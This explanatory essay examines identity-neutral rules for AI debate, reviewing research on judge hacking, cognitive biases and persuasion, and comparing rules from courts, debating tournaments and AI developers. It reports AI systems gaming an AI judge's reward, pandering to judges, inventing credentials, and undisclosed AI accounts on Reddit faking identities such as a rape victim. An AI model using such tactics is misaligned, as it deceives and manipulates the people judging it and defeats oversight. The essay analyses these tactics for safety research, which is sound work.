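# Identity-neutral rules for AI debaters: what they forbid, what they cost and whether they can be enforced

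## What is AI debate, and why would a debater's apparent identity matter?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question. A judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and decides which side wins. Researchers study debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. The winning debater receives a reward, training reinforces whatever produced the win, and researchers hope that honest argument wins most often. An identity-neutral rule forbids debaters from claiming membership of a group, personal experience or loyalty to a party, so that the judge weighs the argument and not the apparent speaker.

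### The debate game

AI debate was proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, based on an instruction such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

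Their worked example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of points for and against both places, because the debaters pick out the single line of argument that decides the answer.

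The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an opponent can refute a debater's lie and win, so both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might be true in some settings and false in others.

They also offered an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. The analogy replaces the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single system proposes an answer x to a question q and H checks it, this setup settles questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts".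 When the number of alternating turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP as well as problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the game's length.

The proof lets the designer choose the judge's procedure, H, to suit the problem, but nobody chooses a human judge's procedure that way. If a human judge gives even a little weight to who seems to be speaking, a debater's best strategy includes seeming to be someone the judge favors.

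This difficulty could not arise in the 2018 paper's one formal experiment. Two debaters disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and they could only reveal pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier that acted as judge. The judge was 88.9% accurate when it saw six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. Because the debaters could show only pixels, they had no way to seem like anyone in particular, as a debater that writes English can.

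### Consultancy and judge hacking

Experimenters usually test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues unopposed for one answer. The judge may question the consultant. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique that trains a model toward answers people rate highly. His consultants had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed them would be right half the time.

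Both arrangements reward persuasion, whatever its source, so a debater can win by exploiting the judge's errors and biases instead of arguing better. This is called judge hacking. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) explains that it should be expected because training changes the debaters but not the judge, which gives a strong debater every chance to discover what works on that particular judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the same thing over-fitting.

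In debate, unlike consultancy, an opponent can point out the trick. This helps only if the judge then discounts it, and Irving and colleagues, who invented debate, were unsure that judges would. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems right. Irving and colleagues expected the best debaters to try to influence this bias in judges, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and would hurt otherwise.

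*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rhetorical devices sway judges when an opponent argues the other side. The researchers built 68 AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they had one side's speeches rewritten around a rhetorical device: an early anchor, extra length, logical fallacies or professional-sounding jargon. Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

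That figure probably overstates the devices' effect somewhat, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI models. No single device had a statistically significant effect on its own. None of the four was a claim about who the speaker is, though jargon comes close because it makes a debater sound like a member of a profession. No published experiment appears to have tested an identity-neutral rule in AI debate, and this one comes closest.

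Apparent identity could plausibly work in the same way. A reader who cannot check every claim has to decide whom to believe, and has some reason to believe a speaker who seems to share their background, because such a person probably wants similar things, may know the situation first-hand and has less reason to mislead. Between people this is often a sensible shortcut. It fails with an AI debater, which has no background and can claim whichever one suits the judge. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast, intuitive thinking to suggest that arguments aligned with a reader's identity may exploit such shortcuts. They analysed 1,532 comments that undisclosed AI accounts had posted on a Reddit debating forum, and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first person. This shows that AI persuaders use the tactic freely,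 but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Questions without an answer key

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, which lets researchers detect judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using an AI judge's scores as the reward, at first with no opponent. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell, a decline that nobody could have seen from the scores alone.

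Questions of value and policy offer no such check. Suppose two debaters argue over whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. One says it is a nurse who works night shifts and can only get to work by driving, and the judge finds for that side. The judge may have seen a real point about shift workers or may just have warmed to a nurse. The verdict doesn't show which, and there is no known correct verdict to compare it with. Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that one could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

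Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion (145 in all). They therefore could not report how often the judge was right, and looked instead at how debaters pick a side. Before a debate, they described to the model a judge whose outlook clashed with the position the model had favoured when asked on its own. The models frequently switched to the side that judge would prefer, and switched much less often when given no description. The actual judge was another AI model that did not play the part described, so the experiment does not show whether pandering helps a debater win. Still, a model that chooses its position to suit the judge could presumably choose an apparent identity in the same way.

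A human judge may also be badly outmatched on policy questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares how well AI systems and 56 elite debaters change people's views on policy. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the positions and had an average of eight paid hours to prepare, but the AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further. These were one-to-one conversations, so the people being persuaded had no opposing debater to help them, as a debate judge would.

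The effect of a debater's apparent identity can be measured even when the right answer is unknown. Liu and colleagues gave each device sometimes to the side that was right and sometimes to the side that was wrong. The 8.6-point shift is toward the side with the device, so calculating it does not require knowing who committed the crime. An experimenter could measure the effect of an identity claim in the same way, by adding it to one side or the other of a debate on road pricing. But this method gives an average over many judges and cannot show whether identity decided a particular verdict, which matters in training because each verdict directly becomes a reward.

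### Judges who already hold a view

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a later study by the same team (Carro, Mester and colleagues), provides the best current evidence on judges with prior beliefs. The team ran five experiments with a total of 507 human judges. Each judge chose which of two statements on a scientific or technical subject was correct, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

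The main result comes from the 92 of the 507 who judged a debate and answered the same question before and after reading it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 judges who dealt with a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. After a debate, 19 judges moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 moved the other way. After a consultancy, 16 moved to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultants changed many minds, but about equally in both directions, and their judges still grew more confident, from an average of 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

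The gain is real but modest. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended with 53 of 92 answers correct (57.6%). Among judges who began with a mistaken view of the general subject, more than half still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group of 89 judges about a related claim that their debate had not covered, and 58.4% answered correctly, which is not reliably better than guessing.

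Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suspect that the stronger AI judges had little to learn from a debate because their training had already covered most of the facts. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a particular belief beforehand, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with debate, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed.

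All the topics were factual. Judges had to decide, for example, whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest in researching them. The team wanted topics that laypeople would find unfamiliar. It left politically polarised topics, where beliefs run stronger, for a separate paper, explaining that they often have no objective answer against which to score a judge. Few people think their own side has a position on supersonic flight, so a debater's apparent identity had little chance to sway the judges.

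Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used more contested claims, about COVID-19 and climate change, but they too kept to claims that reliable sources could settle. Heated but checkable subjects like these would suit a first test of an identity-neutral rule, because the experimenter could see whether an identity claim swayed the judge and, if so, whether it led the judge toward an error.

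### What debaters are free to say

The prompts published by Carro and colleagues give a good picture of present practice. Each debater receives a name and the role of an expert debater. Its goal is to persuade the judge, its guidelines include "use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", and it is reminded that winning is "the primary objective". It may not concede, and it must keep its reasoning consistent with its assigned view, even where that conflicts with what the model knows. Human judges saw only the labels "Debater 1" and "Debater 2" instead of the names, but the debater prompts don't ban identity claims, so a debater could have begun any speech with "as a former airline pilot" without breaking an instruction.

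Kenton and colleagues put the restriction on the judge, whom they told to "ignore persuasive language". But judges can't ignore language they haven't noticed. In the detective-story experiment, where nobody had warned the judges to look for rhetorical devices, only 30% could say afterwards which side had used one. Of those who could, 48% picked that side, compared with 63% of the rest. Liu and colleagues did place one limit on the debaters themselves, who could not make up facts or bring in evidence from outside the story. A debater who invented a career as a pilot would break that rule, though it was meant to keep the debates faithful to the stories and had nothing to do with identity.

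## What would an identity-neutral rule forbid?

Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether a city should let an AI system decide claims for housing benefit, which is public help with rent. The debater in favour says, "As a single mother who waited nine months, and a lifelong Democrat, I know what delay does." An identity-neutral rule would forbid almost all of that sentence. The speaker claims membership of a group (single mothers), personal experience (the nine-month wait) and loyalty to a party (the Democrats). A speaker can make any one of these claims without the others, and the case for banning each is different.

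### The three prohibitions

The ban on claiming group membership would remove "as a single mother", "as a veteran" and, since a profession is a group too, "as a housing lawyer". Such claims may lead judges in the group to trust the debater as one of their own, and may make judges outside it feel they have no standing to disagree. Claiming a profession also leads judges to presume expertise. In an example from *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), one model tries to convince another that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists is Thai, and it begins "As a scholar in the field of international cultural policies". The model is not a scholar, and its invented credential is not evidence that the society's official language is Thai.

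The rule forbids debaters from speaking as members of a group, but they can still talk about the group. For example, a debater may point out that a single parent has no second income to cover rent while a claim is pending. This is a reason to care about delay, and its strength doesn't depend on who gives it.

The ban on claiming personal experience removes "who waited nine months". It also removes "I know", because the wait is the only ground the speaker gives for knowing. The objection is that nobody can examine the claim, though a real nine-month wait would be decent evidence about delay. The opponent can't ask the housing office for the file of a claimant who doesn't exist, and a debater who presses a single mother on whether she sent in her forms on time risks looking callous.

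A ban only on claims of group membership would miss many appeals to personal experience. In the undisclosed AI comments on Reddit that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, 64.7% appealed to personal experience as a source of authority, while 42.9% claimed an identity. So at least a fifth of the comments appealed to experience without claiming an identity. The true share may be lower, because an AI model labelled the comments and seems to have applied the experience label loosely. For example, one comment with that label opens with general remarks about why schools give detention.

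The ban on claiming partisan loyalty removes "and a lifelong Democrat", as it would "we conservatives". Being a Democrat gives a speaker no knowledge of late housing benefit. The label lets a Democratic judge trust the rest of the speech, or a Republican judge dismiss it, without weighing the argument. A label can also make a speaker seem sincere when they profess loyalty to one side and then argue for the other, because they seem to be speaking against their own interest. One of the AI accounts in the Reddit experiment posed as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to a post by the forum's moderators summarised in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Others posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse.

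The categories overlap. Jaidka and Ahmed class "veteran" as an experiential identity, but it is also plainly the name of a group. A rule that banned only one kind of claim would therefore lead to disputes about which phrases it covered, and a debater could often get the same effect by rewording the claim.

With all three bans in force, what remains of the original sentence is "what delay does", which isn't an argument or even a sentence. The speaker never said what delay does. The argument was there only by implication, and the debater would now have to write it out:

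"Some claimants wait months for a decision. Their rent is still due, and a single parent has no second income to cover it, so some families lose their homes. An AI system that decided claims within days would prevent this."

This version is longer and less vivid, but it makes claims that a judge can test about how long people wait, how many lose their homes as a result, and whether the AI system would be faster. The opponent can also answer these claims, and might reply that most long waits come from missing documents, which a faster decision-maker wouldn't supply, or that quick but mistaken refusals also cause people to lose their homes.

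### Narrow, middle and broad versions

A designer who wanted these bans could write them more or less strictly. Three versions cover most of the range:

- Narrow: a debater must not falsely claim, in the first person, to belong to a group, to have had an experience or to be loyal to a party.
- Middle: a debater must not make any identity claim, true or false. An identity claim is an explicit statement by a debater about who it is, what it has lived through or whose side it is on.
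- Broad: a debater must not give any identity signal, which is anything, stated or implied, that leads a judge to infer an identity for the debater.

All three must let the debater say which side of the motion it is arguing. They would then treat ten sentences from the housing-benefit debate as follows.

| Sentence | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As a single mother, I want faster decisions." | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
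| "When I was on benefits, I waited nine months." | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| "We conservatives think the state should pay what it owes on time." | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| "Tests of my political views put me left of centre." | Allows, if true | Forbids | Forbids |
| "I am a language model." | Allows | Forbids, without an exception | Forbids, without an exception |
| "Suppose I were a single mother who had waited nine months." | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
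| "Anyone who has queued at the housing office with a toddler knows what delay does." | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| "One claimant told the city's inquiry, 'I waited nine months and lost my flat.'" | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| "A single parent has no second income to cover the rent." | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| "We should ask who bears the cost of a wrong decision." | Allows | Allows | Allows |

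An identity-neutral rule would allow some uses of "we" and forbid others. In "we should ask", the word refers to everyone following the debate and implies nothing about any of them. "We conservatives" declares loyalty to a group. "We all know what it's like to wait for a letter from the council" sounds as harmless as "we should ask", but even the narrow version of the rule forbids it because it claims a shared experience that an AI system has never had.

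A debater can also invoke the judge's identity without mentioning its own. Jaidka and Ahmed call this identity targeting and found it in 46.1% of the Reddit comments. "You, as a tenant, know what a late payment means" refers only to the judge's identity, so none of the three versions clearly forbids it. Yet it appeals to much the same feelings as "we tenants", which the middle version does forbid. A designer who wanted to stop such appeals would need a separate rule.

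The narrow and middle versions allow a debater to say "Suppose I were a single mother", because the sentence doesn't claim that the debater is one. The broad version forbids it because a judge may forget the word "suppose" and still think of the debater as a mother. The debater loses very little by switching to the third person, as in "imagine a single mother who has waited nine months", which all three versions permit.

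Quoted testimony passes all three because the identity in it belongs to the witness, but only if the debater names a source that the judge can check. Otherwise a debater could invent a witness and attribute to them the life story it is no longer allowed to claim as its own.

As written, the middle version forbids a debater from saying "I am a language model", because that is an explicit statement of who the debater is. But the statement is true and may correct a judge who has mistaken the debater for a person, so most designers would probably want an exception. On this motion, though, the statement could also be used as an argument, because the debater belongs to the class of systems that the city is considering putting in charge. "As an AI system, I never get tired or take bribes" has the same form as "as a single mother, I know what delay does". A sensible exception would let a debater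 confirm that it is an AI system when the judge asks, but not argue from the fact. Better still, whoever runs the debate could tell the judge at the start that both debaters are AI systems.

An admission of political lean raises a similar problem. Researchers can measure a model's lean with political questionnaires, and a judge might reasonably want to know the result. But a debater can also use the admission as a tactic, for example by confessing to a left-wing lean while arguing for a right-wing position, to seem to be arguing against its own inclinations. Here too the organiser can publish the results for both debaters, so that the judge has the information without either side gaining an advantage.

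Some first-person claims to experience could be true of an AI system. Suppose the city had run a trial, and the model that took part in it now says as a debater, "in the trial, I decided 4,000 claims". The narrow version permits this if it is true, so somebody has to check. Under the middle version, the debater would say "in the trial, the system decided 4,000 claims" and cite the city's records, without any loss to the judge.

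The middle version is the easiest to apply consistently, because an enforcer only has to read the words on the page, but it lets hints through. The narrow version requires an enforcer to know facts about the debater. The broad version requires predicting what a judge will infer, and judges differ. One reader may take the remark about queuing with a toddler to mean that the debater is a mother, while another may read it as a figure of speech.

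### Is an invented identity a lie?

An AI system has had no childhood and belongs to no political party, so its claims to either are normally false. A rule requiring debaters to be honest would seem to cover everything in the narrow version already, but that depends on whether a debater's statements count as sincere.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, which are claims the speaker puts forward in earnest as true. An assertion is performative instead when both parties understand that it doesn't directly express what the speaker thinks. A model that writes a persuasive essay or plays a role at a user's request therefore isn't lying, even if it writes things that are false.

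A debater is much like the essay writer. It didn't choose its side, and a judge who understands the set-up knows that. College debating in the United States had a long dispute over the same point, which Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, date to 1954–1966. Tournaments required students to argue both sides of the same motion. Richard Murphy objected that debate is a form of public speaking, in which "a public statement is a public commitment", so nobody should have to advocate what they don't believe. Defenders of the practice replied that debate is a kind of laboratory, where students can safely try out arguments. One of them, Dennis Day, went further and argued that making students speak against their convictions was the best protection against fanaticism. He thought debaters should be sincerely committed to debate itself, as a way for a democracy to make decisions.

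That dispute also involved apparent identity. The motion for 1954–55 was that the United States should recognise the communist government of China, and the military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate it. They worried that a cadet who argued for recognition in uniform would seem to oppose American foreign policy. The uniform would suggest who was speaking even if everyone in the hall understood that the speech was an exercise.

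Some philosophers would extend the performance view beyond debate. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, understands people's interactions with chatbots in general as a form of make-believe. If that is right, a chatbot that says "I waited nine months" is no more lying than an actor who says the same line.

The case for treating debaters as sincere rests on the purpose of AI debate, which is to help a judge find the answer to a question. The judge has to rely on at least some of what the debaters say, so if the facts in a speech are invented, the verdict is useless. A college tournament, by contrast, exists to train the debaters, and little depends on who wins. The old defence of arguing both sides doesn't justify inventing facts. It defended a student's freedom to argue for a policy the student opposed, which a student can do without making up personal history, such as a childhood.

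The most reasonable position seems to be that a debater performs its conclusion but sincerely asserts its evidence. Similarly, a barrister may argue a case without believing in it but may not make up a witness. The definition in *Claude's Constitution* supports this division, because it requires both speakers to know that the statement is a performance. A judge who knows that the sides were assigned knows that "the city should adopt the system" may not be the debater's own opinion, but can't tell from the assignment that the nine-month wait never happened.

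A judge who also knows that the speaker is an AI system can work out that it never waited for housing benefit. Its claim to have done so might then deceive nobody, and so wouldn't break an honesty rule. But the claim could still sway the judge, as a good actor can, so there would still be a reason for an identity-neutral rule to forbid it.

Philosophers also disagree about who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers hold the chatbot's owners responsible, as if it spoke on their behalf. The paper itself argues that people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without treating the chatbot as the responsible speaker. Judges presumably react to the single mother as a speaker too, whichever theory is correct. But if the owners are responsible, an experimenter who tells a debater that only winning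 matters is partly to blame for the single mother it invents.

An honesty rule also has to work in practice, and persuaders often lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports outright false statements in 51% of the conversations with an AI persuader and 49% of those with a human. Persuaders rarely limited themselves to statements that were misleading but technically true, which appeared without false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. An explicit ban on identity claims makes one kind of lie easier to catch, though it doesn't make debaters more honest. Under the middle version, nobody has to establish that the claim is false.

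The two rules also differ in scope. Honesty permits true identity claims that the middle version forbids, such as an accurate report of political lean. But it is stricter about what a debater implies, because Anthropic counts technically true statements and misleading hints as deception if they are meant to create a false impression. By that standard, a debater that talks about queuing with a toddler in order to pass for a parent is being dishonest, even though it makes no identity claim and so doesn't break the middle version.

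### What a speaker is in a position to know

Douglas Walton, a philosopher who catalogued the patterns of everyday argument, gave a name to the reasoning behind "I know what delay does". It is an argument from position to know. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, sets it out in the form that Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008:

- Source E is in a position to know about a subject that includes the proposition p.
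- E asserts that p is true.
- Therefore, p is true.

Walton meant the conclusion to be provisional, so that p is probably true unless someone shows otherwise. The argument can be tested by asking whether E is in a position to know, whether E is honest, and whether E actually said p.

In the running example, E is the debater, and p is the proposition that long delays do claimants serious harm. The premise that E is in a position to know fails. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Argumentation Schemes*, list some things that can put a speaker in that position: years of study, presence at a particular place and time, being the person concerned (as when someone says whether a thing hurts), and public standing. A single mother who had waited nine months could claim to have been present and to be the person concerned, but an AI debater can claim neither.

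Being a Democrat isn't on the list, and it is hard to see how it could be. Party loyalty is relevant, if at all, to honesty, because it encourages judges who trust Democrats to trust this speaker. But the only evidence of that loyalty is the debater's own word. Botting points out that answering "Yes, I am trustworthy" doesn't help a source whose honesty is in doubt.

The other premise, that the debater asserts p, depends on the dispute about performance. If the debater's words are sincere, the premise holds, but the debater has lied about its position to know. If they are a performance, the debater hasn't asserted anything, and this premise fails as well. The performance defence therefore clears the invented mother of lying only by conceding that her story is no evidence of anything.

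An AI system has a more promising claim to expertise through study. A language model has probably read more about housing benefit than most officials have, and could fairly claim to know the subject. This claim is much less useful in a debate, because the opponent is often a copy of the same model, with the same expertise and the opposite conclusion.

A source can even be useful without being honest. Botting imagines a habitual liar whose statements nearly always turn out to be true, and argues that a listener could rely on this person's track record as one relies on a barometer. But a debater with an assigned side has no such track record on the motion itself. In every debate with a right answer, one of the two debaters argues for the wrong one, so debaters' stated conclusions are right exactly half the time. The judge has to look at the reasons, because the bare assertion carries no information.

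This changes when the debater quotes a real person, as in "One claimant told the city's inquiry, 'I waited nine months and lost my flat.'" The source is now the claimant, who was there, so the premise that the source is in a position to know still holds. A review of Walton's *Witness Testimony Evidence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the version of the argument he used for witnesses, which adds the premise that the witness is telling the truth as they know it.

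The judge still has to check the inquiry's record to establish that the claimant said this, and consider whether the claimant was truthful. The review explains that Walton divides the work of testing a witness between the two sides. An opponent who says the testimony conflicts with other evidence has to produce that evidence. An opponent who challenges the witness's trustworthiness only has to raise the question, and the side relying on the witness must then answer it. A debater quoting a claimant can answer by producing the case file or a second account of the same events, but a debater pretending to be a claimant has no case file to produce.

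The quotation also supports less than the original speaker implied. The claimant can vouch for one wait and one lost flat. The debater still has to show by other means how often delay ends that way and whether an AI system would have decided the claim any sooner.

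## What comparable rules already exist?

Courts have long separated the roles of advocate and witness. A lawyer may call a claimant to testify about a nine-month wait, but may not describe one from personal memory while arguing the case. Debating tournaments, AI developers and consumer-protection agencies also limit what speakers may claim about their identity or experience. These rules were not written for AI debaters, but their drafters had to decide what to forbid, who would detect a breach and what the consequences would be.

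### Lawyers at trial

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Model Rule 3.4(e), reproduced in the ABA's *Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel* (2022), forbids a lawyer at trial to "assert personal knowledge of facts in issue except when testifying as a witness". It also forbids the lawyer to state a personal opinion about whether a cause is just, a witness is credible or an accused person is guilty. The Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes the rule in the same words.

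A lawyer suing a housing office therefore can't tell the jury, "I waited nine months for my own claim, so I know how slow they are," even if that is true. In this respect the rule resembles the middle version of an identity-neutral rule, which bans identity claims whether they are true or false. It also means the court doesn't have to look into the lawyer's past.

Group membership gets less attention. A lawyer who mentions having served in the army isn't asserting a fact in issue, unless the case is about the army. The remark might still breach another part of Rule 3.4(e), which bars lawyers from alluding to matters they don't reasonably believe are relevant, but deciding whether it does requires a judgement about relevance.

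The lawyers' rule on opinions is stricter than any of the three versions. Under the middle version, a debater could say "I have studied both sides and I honestly believe the city should adopt the system", because the sentence contains no identity claim, but a lawyer could not say the equivalent. Designers could copy this ban and lose little, since a debater with an assigned side would claim the same conviction whichever side it had.

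Lawyers call it vouching when an advocate lends personal credibility to a witness or a case. The Colorado Bar Association's *Colorado Courtroom Handbook for Civil Trials* (2022) cites *Domingo-Gomez v. People*, a 2005 Colorado Supreme Court decision, for the principle that lawyers may not give their own opinion of a witness's truthfulness. In *People v. Nardine* (2016), the Colorado Court of Appeals disapproved even of a lawyer's comment that he presumed his witnesses were telling the truth.

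In *United States v. Young* (1985), a fraud case, the US Supreme Court explained what is wrong with vouching. The defence lawyer had told the jury that not even the prosecutors believed Young meant to defraud anyone. The prosecutor answered that he did believe it. The Court thought both remarks improper. It warned that when a prosecutor gives an opinion, jurors may suppose that it rests on evidence they haven't seen, and they may defer to the government's judgement instead of forming their own.

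The worry about unseen evidence is stronger in AI debate. Jurors are usually wrong to assume that a prosecutor has further proof, but an AI debater usually does have more relevant information than it has presented, and that gap is the reason for holding the debate. A statement like "I know what delay does" encourages the judge to rely on evidence the debater hasn't presented, which the opponent can't answer.

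Enforcement at trial depends mostly on the opposing lawyer objecting. The judge may then tell the jury to disregard the remark or, in a bad case, stop the trial. If nobody objects, an appeal court normally steps in only for plain error, meaning an obvious mistake that seriously affected the trial. Young's lawyer did not object, and the Supreme Court found no plain error. It overturned a lower court's order for a new trial, partly because the defence had provoked the remark.

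An AI debater also has an opponent with good reason to object, but most debate experiments have no equivalent of a trial judge. In a jury trial, the judge rules on objections and the jury decides the case. The judge in an AI debate would have to do both, and so would have to try to ignore a remark after ruling it improper, which jurors may also find hard.

### Debating tournaments

Human debating competitions mostly make judges responsible for identity neutrality. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), the main international contest for students, has a *Debating and Judging Manual*, first compiled for the 2015 championship. It lists seven duties for speakers and seven kinds of disorderly conduct. The lists cover time limits, interruptions, props and consistency with teammates, but neither restricts what speakers claim about themselves.

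Judges, by contrast, must set aside much of their own background and imagine being an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge and no prior view on the motion. This voter "comes from nowhere", so an Australian judge must expect as much explanation of an Australian example as of any other. Judges must also set aside their taste in speaking styles, and they may count a strong accent against a speaker only if they really can't understand it.

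The single mother's speech in the housing-benefit debate would fall under an instruction for judges to give little credit to mere appeals to emotion or authority, "except where these have rational influence on an argument". A human student who had waited nine months would have some evidence about delay, so the exception could apply. The judge would have to decide how much of the speech's force came from that evidence and how much from sympathy.

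The manual also makes the task harder by requiring judges to credit any claim that isn't wildly implausible or contradictory unless another team rebuts it. Judges may not supply the rebuttal themselves. A nine-month wait is plausible, and the opposing team can't disprove it on the spot. A personal story can therefore survive because the other team can't check it, which is also why it is weak evidence.

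The manual does have a ban based on this kind of unfairness. The last opposition speaker may not introduce a new argument, because nobody will have a chance to respond. The speaker may still offer new rebuttal and examples, so the boundary is sometimes unclear. In doubtful cases, judges consider whether the claim raises an issue that the other side has little or no ability to answer. An enforcer of an identity-neutral rule could apply much the same test to borderline remarks. "Anyone who has queued with a toddler knows what delay does" would probably fail, because an opponent can say little in reply.

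Judges ignore late arguments and speech beyond the time limit, but don't penalise the team further. If a speaker is disruptive, for example by repeatedly interrupting, the chair of the debate calls for order. A separate equity team handles breaches of the tournament's equity policy, which covers racist behaviour. Judges may not change a result to punish such a breach, though they can consider whether offensive remarks made a speaker less persuasive.

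Some motions give the speakers an identity. In a debate on "This House would, as Turkey, intervene in the Syrian Civil War", all four teams argue from Turkey's point of view. No team gains an advantage from this identity, because every team shares it and the judges know the motion assigned it. An organiser of AI debates could likewise tell both debaters to argue from a claimant's standpoint, if the question called for it.

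WUDC has revised the manual several times, most recently for the 2026 championship in Sofia. The instructions on emotion, authority and background still appear almost unchanged in the Spanish-language manual that debateUP (2025) issued for a university league in December 2025. That manual also lists using judging as a form of punishment among common errors. Training material from the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) similarly describes the judge as an average, intelligent listener who keeps specialist knowledge out of the decision.

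Other contests differ on whether speakers may draw on their own lives. The Reagan Foundation's *2027 Official Judge's Handbook* allows students to use examples and experiences from their own states and communities. That suits a competition meant to teach young people to take part in public life, because speaking from experience is part of that skill.

The format described in *Adjudicating a CARD Debate* has nearly the opposite effect, although it doesn't mention personal experience. All evidence must come from a fixed library, and debaters may not bring in outside articles, books or videos. A student could presumably still mention a nine-month wait, but it wouldn't count as evidence unless the library contained a document about it. This kind of rule is attractive for AI debate because software can check whether a quotation appears in a library far more easily than it can decide what a sentence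 implies about the speaker. However, the rule wouldn't stop a debater from telling a life story just to win sympathy.

Kialo, a website where users build trees of written claims for and against a proposition, advises them to make one short point at a time and to support it with evidence and logic. Its tips don't mention impersonal wording, although users who followed them closely would have little room to write about themselves. Some users can edit, move or delete any claim in a discussion, so they can fix a badly worded one instead of penalising its author. For more serious matters, Kialo's *Reporting Breaches of Community Guidelines* directs users to report a claim to the company's support team, which investigates.

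### What AI developers ask of their models

Developers have already written rules for the models likely to serve as debaters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, allows Claude to take on a persona with another name but forbids it from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This rule doesn't help a judge who never thinks to ask or has no chance to question the debaters.

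On politics, the constitution compares Claude's position to that of a mediator or civil servant. It says Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, but should be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold. A debater can do both by arguing its assigned side as well as possible without claiming any loyalty to it.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, has a broader civic purpose. In the October 2025 edition, the company commits to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to erode participation in civic processes. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier edition, which listed a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. A debater that claimed to be a lifelong Democrat after learning that its judge was one would come close to such manipulation. But manipulation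 is much harder to identify than a statement like "I am a Democrat", because an enforcer would need to know why the debater chose that identity.

Both companies also test political behaviour, but their tests measure different things. OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and an AI grader scores the answers for five kinds of bias. One kind is personal political expression, where the model presents a political opinion as its own. This is close to what the ban on partisan loyalty covers, but a designer would have to adapt the test for debate, because a debater has to express opinions such as "The city should adopt the system" when arguing that side. The grader would need to ignore this advocacy and count only statements such as "as a progressive, I support this".

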